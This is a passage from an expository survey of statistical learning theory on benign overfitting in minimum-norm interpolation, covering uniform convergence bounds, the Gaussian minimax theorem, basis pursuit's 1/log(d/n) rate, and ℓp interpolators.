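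Lecué and Shang write ŵ as a ridge estimator in the signal block plus an overfitting component in the tail, and bound these two parts instead of separating bias from variance. The tail matrix is then close to a multiple of the identity by the Dvoretzky–Milman theorem, a geometric result that a random low-dimensional image of a high-dimensional convex body is nearly round. The largest dimension for which this holds for the tail is r_k, up to a constant, so the effective rank has a geometric meaning that does not rely on formulas for ŵ. Their results also allow the signal block to contain more than n directions, or directions other than the k largest, although their lower bound shows that the first k* are the best choice.

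### Inputs that are not Gaussian

The original theorem covers more than Gaussian inputs. It assumes that the components of x along the principal directions, after rescaling to variance 1, are independent and have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Independence is the more restrictive assumption. Bartlett and colleagues point out that it excludes, for example, kernel regression with a continuous kernel on a finite-dimensional space. Kernel regression applies the same estimator to a transformed input, whose features are all functions of the same few original coordinates and so cannot be independent.

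Later work weakens both assumptions. Lecué and Shang obtain the same rate as in the Gaussian case when the projections of the inputs have only about log n finite moments and the noise has slightly more than four. *Benign overfitting without concentration* (2021) assumes a weak small-ball condition, which roughly requires that no projection of the input be too close to zero too often. Hastie and colleagues study a different kind of dependence by passing Gaussian vectors through a random one-layer neural network and regressing on its outputs. For activation functions with no linear part, they prove that the limiting risk is the same as for independent Gaussian coordinates. In their simulations with 200 points and 100 underlying variables, the risk follows the isotropic curve, including its double descent, even when there are many more outputs than underlying variables.

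The hardest assumption to remove has been that the labels are a linear function of the input plus noise that averages to zero at every input. Ohad Shamir has shown that without this assumption, the smallest-ℓ2 interpolator is inconsistent in general.

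## A risk bound for any norm when the inputs are Gaussian

The analysis of the smallest-ℓ2 fit starts from an explicit formula, but for most other norms the smallest-norm fit has no such formula. Uniform convergence is a general tool from learning theory for such cases. One picks a class of models that contains the fitted one with high probability, and proves that test error and training error differ by at most some ε for every model in the class. An interpolator has zero training error, so its test error is at most ε. Test error here is σ² plus the excess risk, so a proof of benign overfitting needs an ε that converges to σ². A bound of 1.1σ² is too weak. Several results from 2019 and 2020 suggested that no argument of this kind could succeed.

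### Why uniform convergence seemed to fail

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, observed that published bounds for neural networks could grow with the size of the training set while the test error fell. They also constructed a linear classifier for which uniform convergence fails. Each input has a short part that determines the label and a long part of noise in D dimensions, with a squared length of about 32. The score is the label times the classifier's output, so it is positive when the answer is correct. After one gradient step from zero on n points, the short part adds 4 to every score. The noise adds about 32 to the score of each training point, but only a random amount of order 32√(n/D) to the score of a new point, which is negligible when D is much larger than n. The classifier is therefore almost always right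 on new data.

If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training input, the scores drop to about 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets all of these points wrong. The reversed data set is exactly as likely as the original, so any collection of data sets with total probability of at least 3/4 must include some data set along with its reversed copy. A uniform bound over that collection therefore has to allow a gap of nearly 1, even if the class contains only classifiers that gradient descent actually produces, all with tiny test error.

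Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, found the same problem in regression. Their data have the structure of the example with five signal coordinates and a million small ones, and the smallest-ℓ2 fit is consistent on them. In a Euclidean ball just large enough to contain the fit, the largest gap between test and training error grows without limit, at least as fast as √(n/s), where s is again the total variance of the tail. A smaller class still leaves a gap. If there is no signal and we reverse the sign of every input, the interpolator of the reversed data predicts −yᵢ at each original point. Its training error on the original data is therefore about 4σ², while its test error is about σ², a gap of about 3σ². A similar argument gives the same gap when there is a signal, for any consistent interpolation method that treats the tail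 symmetrically.

In all these examples, a good model does badly on an unlucky data set. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, pointed out that such examples do not rule out a guarantee of good prediction, which only requires that bad models rarely fit the training data well. Nagarajan and Kolter also limit their claim to two-sided bounds, though they add that essentially all existing techniques prove two-sided bounds.

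Bartlett and Long studied bounds on the excess risk that use only the fitted weights, the sample size n and the confidence level, hold for all data of a given scale, and do not worsen sharply as n grows. For some problems with Gaussian inputs, the fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm has excess risk at most of order 1/√n, yet for most sample sizes any such bound exceeds a fixed constant with probability at least one half.

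The proof pairs each of these easy problems with a hard one, in which the inputs come from a finite list whose length is a constant multiple of n. Some inputs then appear several times in the sample. Merging the repeats and averaging their labels leaves the fit unchanged, and the merged sample has the same distribution as a sample from the easy problem. In the hard problem, however, the fit reproduces label noise at a constant fraction of the inputs on the list, so its excess risk is at least a constant. Because the same fitted weights arise in both problems, a bound that is valid for the hard one must also be large for the easy one.

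### Bounding only the models that fit exactly

Zhou and colleagues proposed considering only models with zero training error and bounding the largest test error among all interpolators of norm at most B. Learning theorists have used this version of uniform convergence for noiseless labels since the 1980s. Zhou and colleagues proved that on their data, in the limit of infinitely many tail coordinates, the largest test error among interpolators with at most α times the minimum norm converges to α²σ². An interpolator whose norm is 10% above the minimum thus has a test error of at most about 1.21σ². They conjectured that a bound of B² times the mean squared length of an input, divided by n, holds much more widely. An older theorem by Srebro and colleagues implied this bound with an extra factor of 200,000 log³n.

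Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, proved the conjecture for Gaussian inputs, with the extra factor tending to 1, and extended it from Euclidean balls to arbitrary compact sets of weight vectors. Let K be such a set. Divide the principal directions into k signal directions and a tail, and let x_N be the tail part of a random input. The theorem uses two measures of the size of K:

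- the Gaussian width W, which is the expected value, over random x_N, of the largest |⟨w, x_N⟩| for w in K;
- the radius ρ, which is the largest standard deviation of ⟨w, x_N⟩ for any single w in K.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every interpolator in K has

test error ≤ (1 + β)/n · [W + (ρ + τ)√(2 ln(32/δ))]²,

where τ is the standard deviation of ⟨w*, x_N⟩ and β = C(√(ln(1/δ)/n) + √(k/n)) for a constant C of at most 66. The theorem requires δ ≤ 1/4 and β ≤ 1. If the signal directions are few and the tail is long, β is small and W dominates the bracket, so the test error is at most about W²/n.

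This does not contradict Bartlett and Long's impossibility result. Koehler and colleagues explain that the bounds it rules out cannot depend on the training error or σ², whereas their own bound applies only at zero training error and limits the test error rather than the excess risk. Their bound also assumes Gaussian inputs, which excludes the finite list in Bartlett and Long's proof.

### The Euclidean ball in three steps

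For the smallest-ℓ2 fit, K is a ball large enough to contain that fit. In the earlier example with n = 100 and s = 10, let σ = 1 and let w* have a single nonzero weight, equal to 1, on a signal coordinate, so ‖w*‖ = 1 in every ℓp norm.

1. Bound the norm. One way to fit the labels is to take w* and add the smallest tail weights that fit the noise. These have length about σ√(n/s), because the tail matrix is close to s times the identity. The smallest interpolator is no longer than this one, so its length is at most about B = ‖w*‖ + σ√(n/s), which is 1 + √10 ≈ 4.16.
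2. Multiply by the width. The largest output of a weight vector of length B on x_N is B times the length of x_N, so W is about B√s ≈ 13.2.
3. Square and divide by n. The result is B²s/n = 173/100 ≈ 1.73.

In symbols, the three steps give the leading term

test error ≲ (σ + ‖w*‖√(s/n))².

The noise contributes exactly σ for every value of s, because a smaller tail variance forces longer weights to fit the noise but reduces the width per unit of length by the same factor. The constant in front of the bound therefore matters, since an extra factor of 2 would allow an excess risk of σ² and the bound would no longer prove benign overfitting.

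The bound of 1.73 is above the noise floor of 1, but it approaches 1 as s/n goes to zero. Ten times as many points, or a tail with a tenth of the variance, would give (1 + 0.1)² = 1.21, and a hundredfold change in either would give 1.06. The tail must still contain far more directions of similar variance than there are points, or the estimate of the norm in step 1 fails.

The actual test error in the example is about 1.05. Step 1 causes most of the discrepancy because it adds the lengths of the signal weights and the noise-fitting weights. These weights occupy different coordinates, so their squared lengths add instead. The formula of Zhou and colleagues for the expected squared length of the fit gives about 10.45, against 4.16² ≈ 17.3 in the bound. Multiplying 10.45 by s/n gives 1.045, very close to the actual error. With the theorem's explicit constants (C = 66) and five signal directions,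 β does not fall below 1 until n reaches about 51,000, so the theorem proves convergence but gives no usable number for a sample of 100.

Koehler and colleagues obtain consistency as n grows if some choice of signal block and tail satisfies k/n → 0, ‖w*‖√(s/n) → 0 and n/R_k → 0. These are nearly the conditions of Bartlett, Long and colleagues, but the condition on the signal involves only the variance of the tail instead of the total variance. The rate is slightly worse because the bound contains √(k/n) where the earlier one has k/n. However, the result covers every interpolator of low norm, which is useful because an algorithm rarely finds the exact minimum.

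### The Gaussian minimax theorem

The proof has to bound the excess risk of the worst interpolator in K, and the difficulty is the n × d random matrix of inputs. As in the lower bound for exact fitting, let v = Σ^(1/2)(w − w*) and let Z be the matrix of rescaled inputs. We want to maximise the excess risk ‖v‖² over the v that correspond to some w in K and satisfy Zv = ξ. A standard way to replace the constraint Zv = ξ with a penalty is to minimise ‖v‖² + ⟨λ, Zv − ξ⟩ over a vector λ of n multipliers. The minimum is ‖v‖² if Zv = ξ and minus infinity otherwise.

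The matrix now appears only in the product λᵀZv. The Gaussian minimax theorem, which Yehoram Gordon proved in 1985, compares this problem with a simpler one in which

λᵀZv is replaced by ‖λ‖⟨H, v⟩ + ‖v‖⟨G, λ⟩,

where G and H are independent Gaussian vectors with n and d entries. In the example, this exchanges about 100 million random numbers for about one million. The probability that the value of the original problem exceeds a given threshold is at most about twice the corresponding probability for the simpler one.

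The simpler problem is easy to solve. The opponent's best reply turns the constraint into ‖ ‖v‖G − ξ ‖ ≤ ⟨H, v⟩. The vectors G and ξ are nearly orthogonal, with squared lengths near n and nσ², so the squared left-hand side is about n(‖v‖² + σ²). Hence

‖v‖² + σ² ≤ about ⟨H, v⟩²/n.

The left side is the test error, and the largest value of ⟨H, v⟩ over the set is essentially its Gaussian width.

Bounding the norm of the smallest interpolator requires the comparison in the opposite direction, which Gordon's theorem alone does not give. *The Gaussian min-max theorem in the Presence of Convexity* (2014) proves it for problems that are convex in one variable and concave in the other, such as finding the smallest norm, because one can then swap the minimum and maximum without changing the value. Gordon's one-sided comparison is enough for finding the worst interpolator, which is not a convex problem.

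### Models that nearly interpolate

Few training runs reach zero training error exactly. Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Optimistic Rates*, used the same comparison theorem to bound the test error of every weight vector in K, interpolating or not. Up to lower-order terms,

√(test error) ≤ √(training error) + W/√n.

This explains why the strength of a penalty hardly matters when overfitting is benign. Suppose a model has learned the signal, has residuals of size σ, and then uses the tail to remove a fraction θ of each residual. The square root of the training error falls to (1 − θ)σ. The extra weights have length θσ√(n/s), which raises W/√n by θσ, so the sum of the two terms stays at about σ. Under the three conditions for consistency, Zhou and colleagues prove that the test error converges to σ² uniformly over all least-squares fits whose length is capped at ‖w*‖ or any larger value.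 In their simulation with 600 points, 20 times as many dimensions and σ² = 0.5, the test error of ridge regression is roughly flat once the fit is longer than w*, and the bound stays close to it for every penalty.

Ridge regression with the best penalty needs only the first two conditions. If the penalty is not tuned, it also needs the third, n/R_k → 0.

The bound recovers the exact known limiting risk in two settings where overfitting is not benign, the smallest-ℓ2 fit on isotropic Gaussian data and ordinary least squares when d is less than n. However, its lower-order error shrinks only like n^(−1/4), while the true fluctuations for least squares at a fixed ratio of d to n shrink like n^(−1/2). Zhou and colleagues show that no uniform argument based only on the size of the training error can generally do better.

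### Other norms, and least squares on the signal block

The three steps work for any norm once the dual norm takes the place of Euclidean length. Let κ be the expected dual norm of x_N. The noise then costs about σ√n/κ in norm, and a ball of radius B has width Bκ, so the leading term becomes

(σ + ‖w*‖κ/√n)².

For the Euclidean norm, κ is about √s.

Barzilai and Shamir give a shorter argument for Gaussian inputs that shows what the fit does with the signal. Fix the weights w_S on the signal block, and let z be the vector of residuals that the tail must fit. By the dual form described earlier, the cheapest tail weights have norm equal to the largest ⟨z, λ⟩ for which the inputs' tail parts, combined with coefficients λ, have dual norm at most 1. A combination of independent Gaussian vectors with coefficients λ has the same distribution as ‖λ‖₂ times a single one. Its dual norm is therefore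 about κ‖λ‖₂, and when the tail is long enough this holds for all λ at once. The allowed λ fill a nearly round ball of radius 1/κ, and the largest value of ⟨z, λ⟩ on such a ball is

‖z‖₂/κ.

The cost of fitting the residuals is thus proportional to their Euclidean length, whatever norm the algorithm minimises. Moreover, ‖z‖₂² is about n times σ² + ‖Σ_S^(1/2)(w_S − w*_S)‖², the test error of the signal weights alone. For an ℓp norm, the full problem is then to choose w_S so as to minimise approximately

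‖w_S‖ₚᵖ + (n/κ²)^(p/2) · (σ² + ‖Σ_S^(1/2)(w_S − w*_S)‖²)^(p/2).

If n is much larger than κ², the second term dominates and the fit on the signal block is effectively least squares. Otherwise the norm of w_S matters, and the fit shrinks the signal.

κ depends strongly on the norm. For a tail of m coordinates with standard deviation a, κ grows like a·m^(1/q), where q is the dual exponent. The table applies the two formulas above to the running example. Its last column gives the fitted weight on the coordinate whose true weight is 1, ignoring the estimation error from having only 100 points.

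| Norm minimised | κ | Leading term of the bound | Fitted signal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1.5 | 0.37 | 1.08 | 0.99 |
| ℓ2 | 3.16 | 1.73 | 0.91 |
| ℓ4 | 87 | 94 | 0.07 |
| ℓ∞ | 2,520 | 64,000 | 0.006 |

Predicting zero for every input has a test error of 2 here, so the bounds for ℓ4 and ℓ∞ are uninformative. The fits are also nearly as bad as predicting zero. Tiny weights on a million coordinates have a tiny ℓ∞ norm but can together produce large outputs, so the smallest-ℓ∞ fit uses the tail to reproduce the signal as well as the noise. But if the variance of each tail coordinate were 10⁻¹³ instead of 10⁻⁵, κ would be 0.25 for the ℓ∞ norm, the leading term would be 1.05, and the fitted signal weight would be 1.

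By contrast, fitting the noise adds between 0.0001σ² and 0.0002σ² to the test error for all four norms, so on these data the choice of norm affects the test error almost entirely through the signal.

### General conditions and what remains open

Koehler and colleagues state conditions for consistency that apply to every norm. They define two effective ranks of the tail, both with κ² in the numerator:

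- r is κ² divided by the largest variance of ⟨w, x_N⟩ for any w of norm 1;
- R is κ² divided by the squared typical standard deviation, on new inputs, of the weight vector of norm 1 that produces the largest output on a given random x_N.

A large R means that the smallest-norm weights that fit one point's noise have little effect at other points. The smallest-norm interpolator is consistent if, for some split into a signal block and a tail, k/n → 0, ‖w*‖κ/√n → 0, r → ∞ and n/R → 0.

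A further technical condition holds automatically for ℓp norms when the covariance is diagonal and the tail is a set of coordinates. In the Euclidean case, R is essentially the effective rank of Bartlett, Long and colleagues, and the condition on R implies the condition on r. For the ℓ1 norm, the conditions led to the first proof that the interpolator can be consistent when the labels are noisy and the inputs are Gaussian, though only in dimensions exponentially large in n.

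Nobody has shown that these conditions are necessary for general norms. For the ℓ2 norm, the lower bounds of Bartlett, Long and colleagues nearly match them, but the proof of those bounds relies on the explicit formula for the minimum-ℓ2-norm interpolator.

The other limitation is the Gaussian assumption. Koehler and colleagues allow somewhat more general noise, but their proof needs Gaussian inputs, and they expected a similar bound to hold much more widely. The dual argument could fail for other inputs, because the dual norm of a combination can then depend on more than the Euclidean length of λ. Barzilai and Shamir repair this step for p above 1 with a central limit argument, and show that it can fail for ℓ1.

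Kur and Pathak (2026), in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, assume isotropic Gaussian inputs and use high-dimensional geometry instead of the minimax theorem. They bound how much the smallest-norm fit shrinks the signal, assuming that the noise is harder to fit than the signal and that the norm's unit ball has, after rescaling, the same variance in every direction. They caution that the familiar ℓp norms all satisfy such regularity conditions on the unit ball, so studying only these norms can hide how much the ball's shape matters.

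## Regression with the smallest ℓ1 norm

On isotropic inputs, the smallest-ℓ2 fit loses most of the signal once d is much larger than n. The smallest-ℓ1 fit can recover that signal exactly if the labels contain no noise and the ground truth is sparse, meaning that few of its weights are nonzero. Signal processing researchers introduced this estimator in the 1990s as basis pursuit. With noisy labels, the smallest-ℓ1 fit still keeps the signal, but fitting the noise adds so much error that its excess risk on isotropic Gaussian inputs falls only like 1/log(d/n). For some other inputs, the risk grows with the sample size.

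### Recovery without noise

Take isotropic Gaussian inputs and a ground truth whose only non-zero weight is 1, on the first coordinate. Let column j hold the values of coordinate j at the n training points. Any other interpolator must reproduce all or part of the first column with a combination of the other columns. Taking inner products with the first column shows that reproducing all of it requires weights whose absolute values sum to at least about 1/M, where M is the largest absolute correlation between the first column and any other. Reproducing a fraction of it requires at least about that fraction of 1/M. For n = 1,000 and d = 1,000,000, M is about 0.16, so fully replacing the true weight raises the ℓ1 norm from 1 to at least about 6. The ℓ2 norm can instead fall from 1 to about √(n/d) ≈ 0.03, because the replacement weights can be spread over a million columns.

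Ju, Lin and Liu (2020) prove a bound in *Overfitting Can Be Harmless for Basis Pursuit, But Only to a Degree* that implies exact recovery when s of the true weights are non-zero and all correlations between columns are below 1/(4s − 1). Meeting this condition takes on the order of s² log d samples. Finer arguments from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, show that about s log(d/s) samples are enough.

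The standard method for noisy labels is the LASSO, which minimises the squared training error plus a multiple of the ℓ1 norm. With a suitable multiple, it sets to zero most weights that may seem useful only because of noise, and leaves the noise in the training residuals. Its excess risk is then of order σ²s log(d)/n, as Donhauser, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022) recall in *Fast Rates for Noisy Interpolation Require Rethinking the Effects of Inductive Bias*. This is the minimax rate, the fastest rate any estimator can achieve for the worst-case error over such sparse problems. With s = 5, n = 10,000 and d = 100,000,000, and ignoring constants, it is about 0.009σ². Basis pursuit has an excess risk of about 0.11σ² on the same data, roughly twelve times as much.

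### At most n weights to hold the noise

The difference comes from the number of weights that basis pursuit uses. Ju and colleagues prove that some smallest-ℓ1 fit has at most n non-zero weights. If a smallest-ℓ1 fit has more, the columns with non-zero weights are more than n vectors of length n, so they are linearly dependent and some nontrivial combination of them is zero. Adding a multiple of that combination to the weights changes no training prediction. Until a weight reaches zero, the ℓ1 norm changes linearly along this line, and since it is already minimal, it must stay constant. Moving along the line until a weight reaches zero therefore gives another smallest-ℓ1 fit with fewer non-zero weights, and repeating this step leaves at most n. For Gaussian inputs, the smallest-ℓ1 fit is unique with probability one, so it has at most n non-zero weights.

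The ℓ2 fit spreads the noise over all d coordinates instead. Muthukumar and colleagues illustrate the benefit with Fourier features sampled at n evenly spaced points. The d features fall into n groups of d/n, and the features in a group take the same values at every training point. To fit pure noise, the coefficients in each group must sum to a value with variance σ²/n. Minimizing the ℓ2 norm splits this sum equally among the d/n features, which are uncorrelated at new inputs, so each group adds σ²/d to the risk and the n groups add σ²n/d. The ℓ1 norm is the same for every split that does not mix signs, including the one that puts the whole sum on a single feature. With that split, the n groups add σ² to the risk, however large d is.

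Chatterji and Long (2021), in *Foolish Crowds Support Benign Overfitting*, compare the ℓ2 effect to the wisdom of the crowd, except that the crowd here is "foolish": each of its many members holds a small, harmless piece of the noise. They turned this into a lower bound for Gaussian data in which k coordinates of variance 1 carry the signal and the others have a small variance ε. If σ is at least a fixed fraction of ‖w*‖ and k is small compared with n, every interpolator with at most m non-zero weights, where m ≥ n, has excess risk at least a constant times

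σ²n / (m log²(3d/m)).

The proof gives a lower bound on the length of the tail weights needed to fit the noise. The noise vector has length about σ√n. A weight vector of length 1 on any m tail coordinates produces training predictions of length at most a constant times √ε · √m · log(3d/m). Dividing the first length by the second gives the lower bound. The excess risk from the tail is ε times the squared length of the tail weights, so ε cancels when the bound is substituted. An interpolator could avoid this excess risk only by fitting noise with the k signal coordinates, which would distort their weights by at least as much.

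For basis pursuit, m = n, so the bound is σ²/log²(3d/n). For Gaussian matrices, the length estimate holds with the square root of the logarithm, and the same argument then removes one of the two logarithms, giving σ²/log(d/n). Muthukumar and colleagues had found this order for isotropic inputs and w* = 0.

The lower bound applies even when the ground truth is sparse. With five signal coordinates, d = n², ε = 1/n² and σ² = ‖w*‖² = 1, the excess risk of the ℓ2 fit is of order 1/n, and the excess risk of basis pursuit is at least of order 1/log² n. If σ² and ‖w*‖² both grow like log² n, the ℓ2 fit is still consistent but basis pursuit is not.

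In the earlier example with 100 points, five signal coordinates and a million small ones, the ℓ2 fit shrinks every signal weight by about a tenth, and absorbing noise in the small coordinates adds 0.0001σ² to its excess risk. By a rough calculation, basis pursuit shrinks the signal weights by about a thousandth of σ, but absorbing noise in the small coordinates adds about 0.11σ². If σ² = 1 and all five signal weights are 1, the excess risk is about 0.16 for basis pursuit and 0.083 for the ℓ2 fit. If the signal weights are 3 instead, the excess risk of the ℓ2 fit rises to about 0.41, while that of basis pursuit stays at 0.16.

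### The 1/log(d/n) rate

Ju and colleagues later gave an upper bound for basis pursuit. For isotropic Gaussian inputs and a very sparse ground truth, the ℓ2 norm of the error in the weights is at most about σ(2 + 8(7n/log d)^(1/4)) when d is between (16n)⁴ and a limit exponential in n. The bound falls as d grows and does not depend on the size of w*, whereas the error of the minimum-ℓ2-norm fit grows with that size. But the bound stays above 2σ, and it requires at least about 100,000 data points and more than 10²⁴ weights. Their simulations show the same trends at n = 500.

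Chinot, Löffler and van de Geer obtained an excess risk of order σ² for a wider class of inputs, even when an adversary chooses the noise. This order is the best possible against an adversary. They conjectured that basis pursuit is also inconsistent when the noise is independent. Koehler and colleagues then proved consistency when the irrelevant coordinates have low variance and log d grows faster than n. The isotropic case with a non-zero signal remained open.

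Wang, Donhauser and Yang (2021) disproved the conjecture in *Tight bounds for minimum l1-norm interpolation of noisy data*. For isotropic Gaussian inputs and Gaussian noise, they show that with high probability

| excess risk − σ²/log(d/n) | ≤ c σ²/log(d/n)^(3/2)

for a constant c, where log is the natural logarithm. The theorem requires n to be large enough, d to lie between a constant times n log² n and e to the power of a constant times n^(1/5), and the ground truth to have at most a constant times n/log(d/n)⁵ non-zero weights. The leading term is about 0.26σ² for d/n = 50 and 0.11σ² for d/n = 10,000. If d = n², it equals σ²/log n, so going from 100 points to 10,000 only halves the risk.

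A short calculation in the spirit of their proof shows where the logarithm comes from. Let w* = 0. The Gaussian minimax theorem replaces the fitting problem by a simpler one: find the w of smallest ℓ1 norm with

⟨H, w⟩² ≥ n(σ² + ‖w‖₂²),

where H is a Gaussian vector with d entries. A unit of weight on coordinate j adds |Hⱼ| to the inner product, so the solution prefers coordinates where |Hⱼ| is large. Putting all the weight on the largest one would make ‖w‖₂ too big. The best compromise gives coordinate j a weight proportional to |Hⱼ| − t if |Hⱼ| exceeds a threshold t, and zero otherwise. The best threshold lets n of the d coordinates through, in agreement with the limit of n non-zero weights. If δ is the average of (|Hⱼ| − t)² over these n coordinates, solving for the scale of w gives

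excess risk = σ²δ/(1 − δ).

When a Gaussian value exceeds a large t, the excess is roughly exponential with mean 1/t, so δ is about 2/t². A fraction n/d of the values exceeds t when t² is about 2 log(d/n), which gives δ ≈ 1/log(d/n).

The table uses σ² = 1 and compares the leading term with the formula that uses the exact Gaussian δ. The last column gives the noise that the ℓ2 fit absorbs on the same inputs.

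| d/n | 1/log(d/n) | δ/(1 − δ) | ℓ2 fit, noise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.072 | 0.075 | 0.000001 |

The leading term is accurate even for moderate d/n. The theorem alone does not guarantee this, because its error term is smaller than the leading term only by a factor of √log(d/n). The table also shows that more data can increase the risk. With d fixed at 20,000, raising n from 400 to 2,000 lowers d/n from 50 to 10 and raises the risk from about 0.27σ² to 0.45σ², because the model has to fit five times as many noisy labels with the same number of columns.

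The ℓ1 norm is nevertheless the better choice on isotropic data unless the noise is strong. Wang and colleagues simulated n = 400 and d = 20,000 with only one nonzero true weight, equal to 1. The risk of basis pursuit rose in proportion to σ², as the formula predicts, while the ℓ2 fit had almost the same risk at every noise level because it lost nearly all of the signal. By the formulas, the ℓ2 fit has lower risk only when σ² exceeds about 4, where both fits are about as bad as predicting zero.

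The proof needs unusual precision. Wang and colleagues first bound the ℓ1 distance between the fit and w*, starting from the older bounds of order σ², and then bound the risk of every interpolator within that distance. The general bound of Koehler and colleagues is too coarse for the second step. It uses the inequality ⟨H, w⟩ ≤ ‖w‖₁ · max|Hⱼ|, which is an equality only if all the weight lies on the largest entries, whereas the solution spreads its weight over n coordinates. Even with the exact ℓ1 norm, this inequality gives a risk bound of σ² log(n)/log(d/n), which stays at σ² when d = n². Wang and colleagues instead follow the family of thresholded vectors described above and show that the worst interpolator corresponds to one of them. The first step must be precise too. A relative error of order 1/log²(d/n) in the ℓ1 distance preserves the exact leading term, and one of order 1/log(d/n)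 preserves the rate, but an error of a constant factor would bring the bound back to order σ². They do not know whether the problem itself requires this much precision or only their method does.

### Very small and very large dimensions

If d is a fixed multiple of n, no interpolator is consistent. Yue Li and Yuting Wei analysed the minimum-ℓ1-norm interpolator when n, d and the number of non-zero true weights all grow in proportion. They proved that its risk can fall and rise several times as d/n increases, which they call multiple descent. On isotropic inputs, the risk of the minimum-ℓ2-norm interpolator has only one peak, at d = n. The extra rises and falls of the ℓ1 risk come from the interaction between the sparsity of the true weights and d/n.

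If d is exponential in n, basis pursuit loses the signal as well. Among so many columns, some irrelevant ones closely resemble the true ones, and the fit uses them instead. Ju and colleagues observe that the risk therefore climbs back towards that of predicting zero after its second descent. They show that the largest correlation between columns is at most about 5.3√(log(d)/n), a bound that is small only when log d is small compared with n. When the signal is well above the noise, the second descent still lasts much longer than for the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ2 risk starts to climb at about d = n‖w*‖/(‖w*‖ − σ), which is only slightly above n if the signal is very strong. If ‖w*‖ is at most σ, the ℓ2 risk never climbs.

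### Inputs of random sign

Wang and colleagues also ran their simulation at n = 400 with log-normal inputs and with random-sign inputs (+1 or −1 with equal probability). The risk followed σ²/log(d/n) in both cases, and they conjectured that their theorem extends to a broader class of distributions. Barzilai and Shamir have since shown that benign overfitting with the ℓ1 norm can fail completely for random-sign inputs if the dimension is large enough.

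In their example the first coordinate is +1 or −1, and all others are +a or −a for some a between 0 and 1, all independent and equally likely. The ground truth is zero and d is greater than 2n·2ⁿ. For a suitable noise distribution with variance σ², every smallest-ℓ1 interpolator has excess risk at least

σ² log(n)/9

with probability at least 1/5. The overfitting is therefore catastrophic, although the bound grows very slowly.

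The proof starts from the number of columns. A column of random signs can take 2ⁿ patterns, and the tail has at least 2n·2ⁿ columns, so with probability at least 1 − e⁻ⁿ every pattern occurs. Suppose the first weight is w₁ and the tail has to fit the remaining residuals z₁, …, zₙ. One unit of tail weight changes each prediction by at most a, so the tail needs an ℓ1 norm of at least max|zᵢ|/a. This amount is also enough, because any vector whose entries lie between −1 and 1 is a weighted average of sign patterns, and all of them are available. The smallest-ℓ1 fit therefore chooses w₁ to minimise

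|w₁| + (1/a) · max |ξᵢ − xᵢ₁w₁|,

where xᵢ₁ is the first coordinate of the i-th input. Because a is less than 1, the second term dominates, and the fit makes the largest residual as small as possible. Since xᵢ₁ is +1 or −1, the residual has the same size as xᵢ₁ξᵢ − w₁. The best w₁ is therefore exactly halfway between the largest and the smallest of the values xᵢ₁ξᵢ.

One outlier is enough to pull this midpoint away from zero. Barzilai and Shamir give the noise a random sign and a size of c with probability 1 − 1/n and c(1 + √log n) with probability 1/n, where c is a scaling factor. With probability at least 1/e, exactly one training label has the larger noise. The midpoint is then at least σ√(log n)/3 away from zero, and squaring this distance gives the bound.

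For n = 10 the construction needs just over 20,480 coordinates. One outlier has size 2.03σ and the other nine noise values have size 0.81σ. Unless those nine all push the first weight in the same direction as the outlier does, that weight has absolute value 0.61σ, which alone adds 0.37σ² to the risk. At n = 100 the first weight adds about 1.06σ², compared with about 0.01σ² for a least-squares estimate of the same weight.

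When log d is much larger than n, Gaussian columns reach about equally far in every direction. The ℓ1 norm needed to fit the residuals is then proportional to their Euclidean length, as in the dual argument for Gaussian inputs, and an outlier has little effect. Sign columns reach √n·a along a direction that weights all training points equally, but only a along a direction that changes the prediction at a single point. Fitting one outlier with the tail features therefore takes a large ℓ1 norm, and the fit reduces this norm by distorting the first weight.

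The two results can be compared directly only when d is even larger than the counterexample requires. When d is just above 2n·2ⁿ, log d is only about 0.7n, but the consistency result of Koehler and colleagues needs log d to grow faster than n. Both results apply when d = 2^(n²), for example, and overfitting is then benign for Gaussian inputs but not for random-sign inputs with the same covariance.

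The main limit of the result is that it needs a dimension exponential in n. The proof depends on every sign pattern being present, and at n = 100 the result already requires more than 10³² coordinates. The simulations at n = 400 do not contradict it, because no computer can hold 2⁴⁰⁰ columns. They are also compatible with a theorem for random signs in the range of d that Wang and colleagues cover, which stops well short of 2ⁿ. The ℓ1 fit can do badly in far smaller dimensions, as it did much worse than the others in the experiment with 2,000 cosine features. But those features depend on one another, and the counterexample does not explain the poor fit there.

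The result also depends on the choice of noise, whose distribution changes with n so that a sample contains one outlier on average. For large n, the outliers all pull w₁ in the same direction in about 48% of samples, and w₁ is exactly zero in the rest. With Gaussian noise, the midpoint between the largest and smallest noise values has a variance of about 0.41σ²/log n, so the error in the first weight would slowly go to zero. The risk would then depend on the tail weights. The smallest-ℓ1 fit does not determine these uniquely, because the tail contains many identical columns, and dividing a weight among copies lowers the risk without changing the ℓ1 norm.

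## Sparse regression with norms between ℓ1 and ℓ2

On isotropic inputs, the minimum-ℓ2-norm interpolator spreads the noise so widely that the noise adds only about σ²n/d to the excess risk, but it loses almost all of the signal when d is much larger than n. The minimum-ℓ1-norm interpolator keeps a sparse signal, but fitting the noise adds about σ²/log(d/n) to the excess risk. Donhauser and colleagues proved that minimizing an ℓp norm with 1 < p < 2 can avoid most of both errors. With p = 1.1 and d = n², for example, the excess risk falls roughly like n^(−0.7).

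### Signal lost and noise absorbed

Their theorem concerns isotropic Gaussian inputs, Gaussian noise whose variance σ² stays of constant size as n grows, and a ground truth with a single non-zero weight, equal to 1. Up to constants, the excess risk of the smallest-ℓp fit is then the larger of two terms:

- σ^(4−2p) q^p d^(2p−2)/n^p, the signal lost;
- σ²n/d, multiplied by a factor of at most e^(Cq)/q for a constant C, the noise absorbed.

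The upper and lower bounds have the same signal term. The noise term in the lower bound is σ²n/d, which Muthukumar and colleagues had shown to be the least that any interpolator can add. The noise term in the upper bound has an extra factor, but this factor is constant for a fixed p, so the two bounds have the same order.

The result holds with a probability that tends to 1 as d grows, and it requires three things:

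- n is larger than some constant;
- d lies between n and n^(q/2), with a margin of logarithmic factors at both ends;
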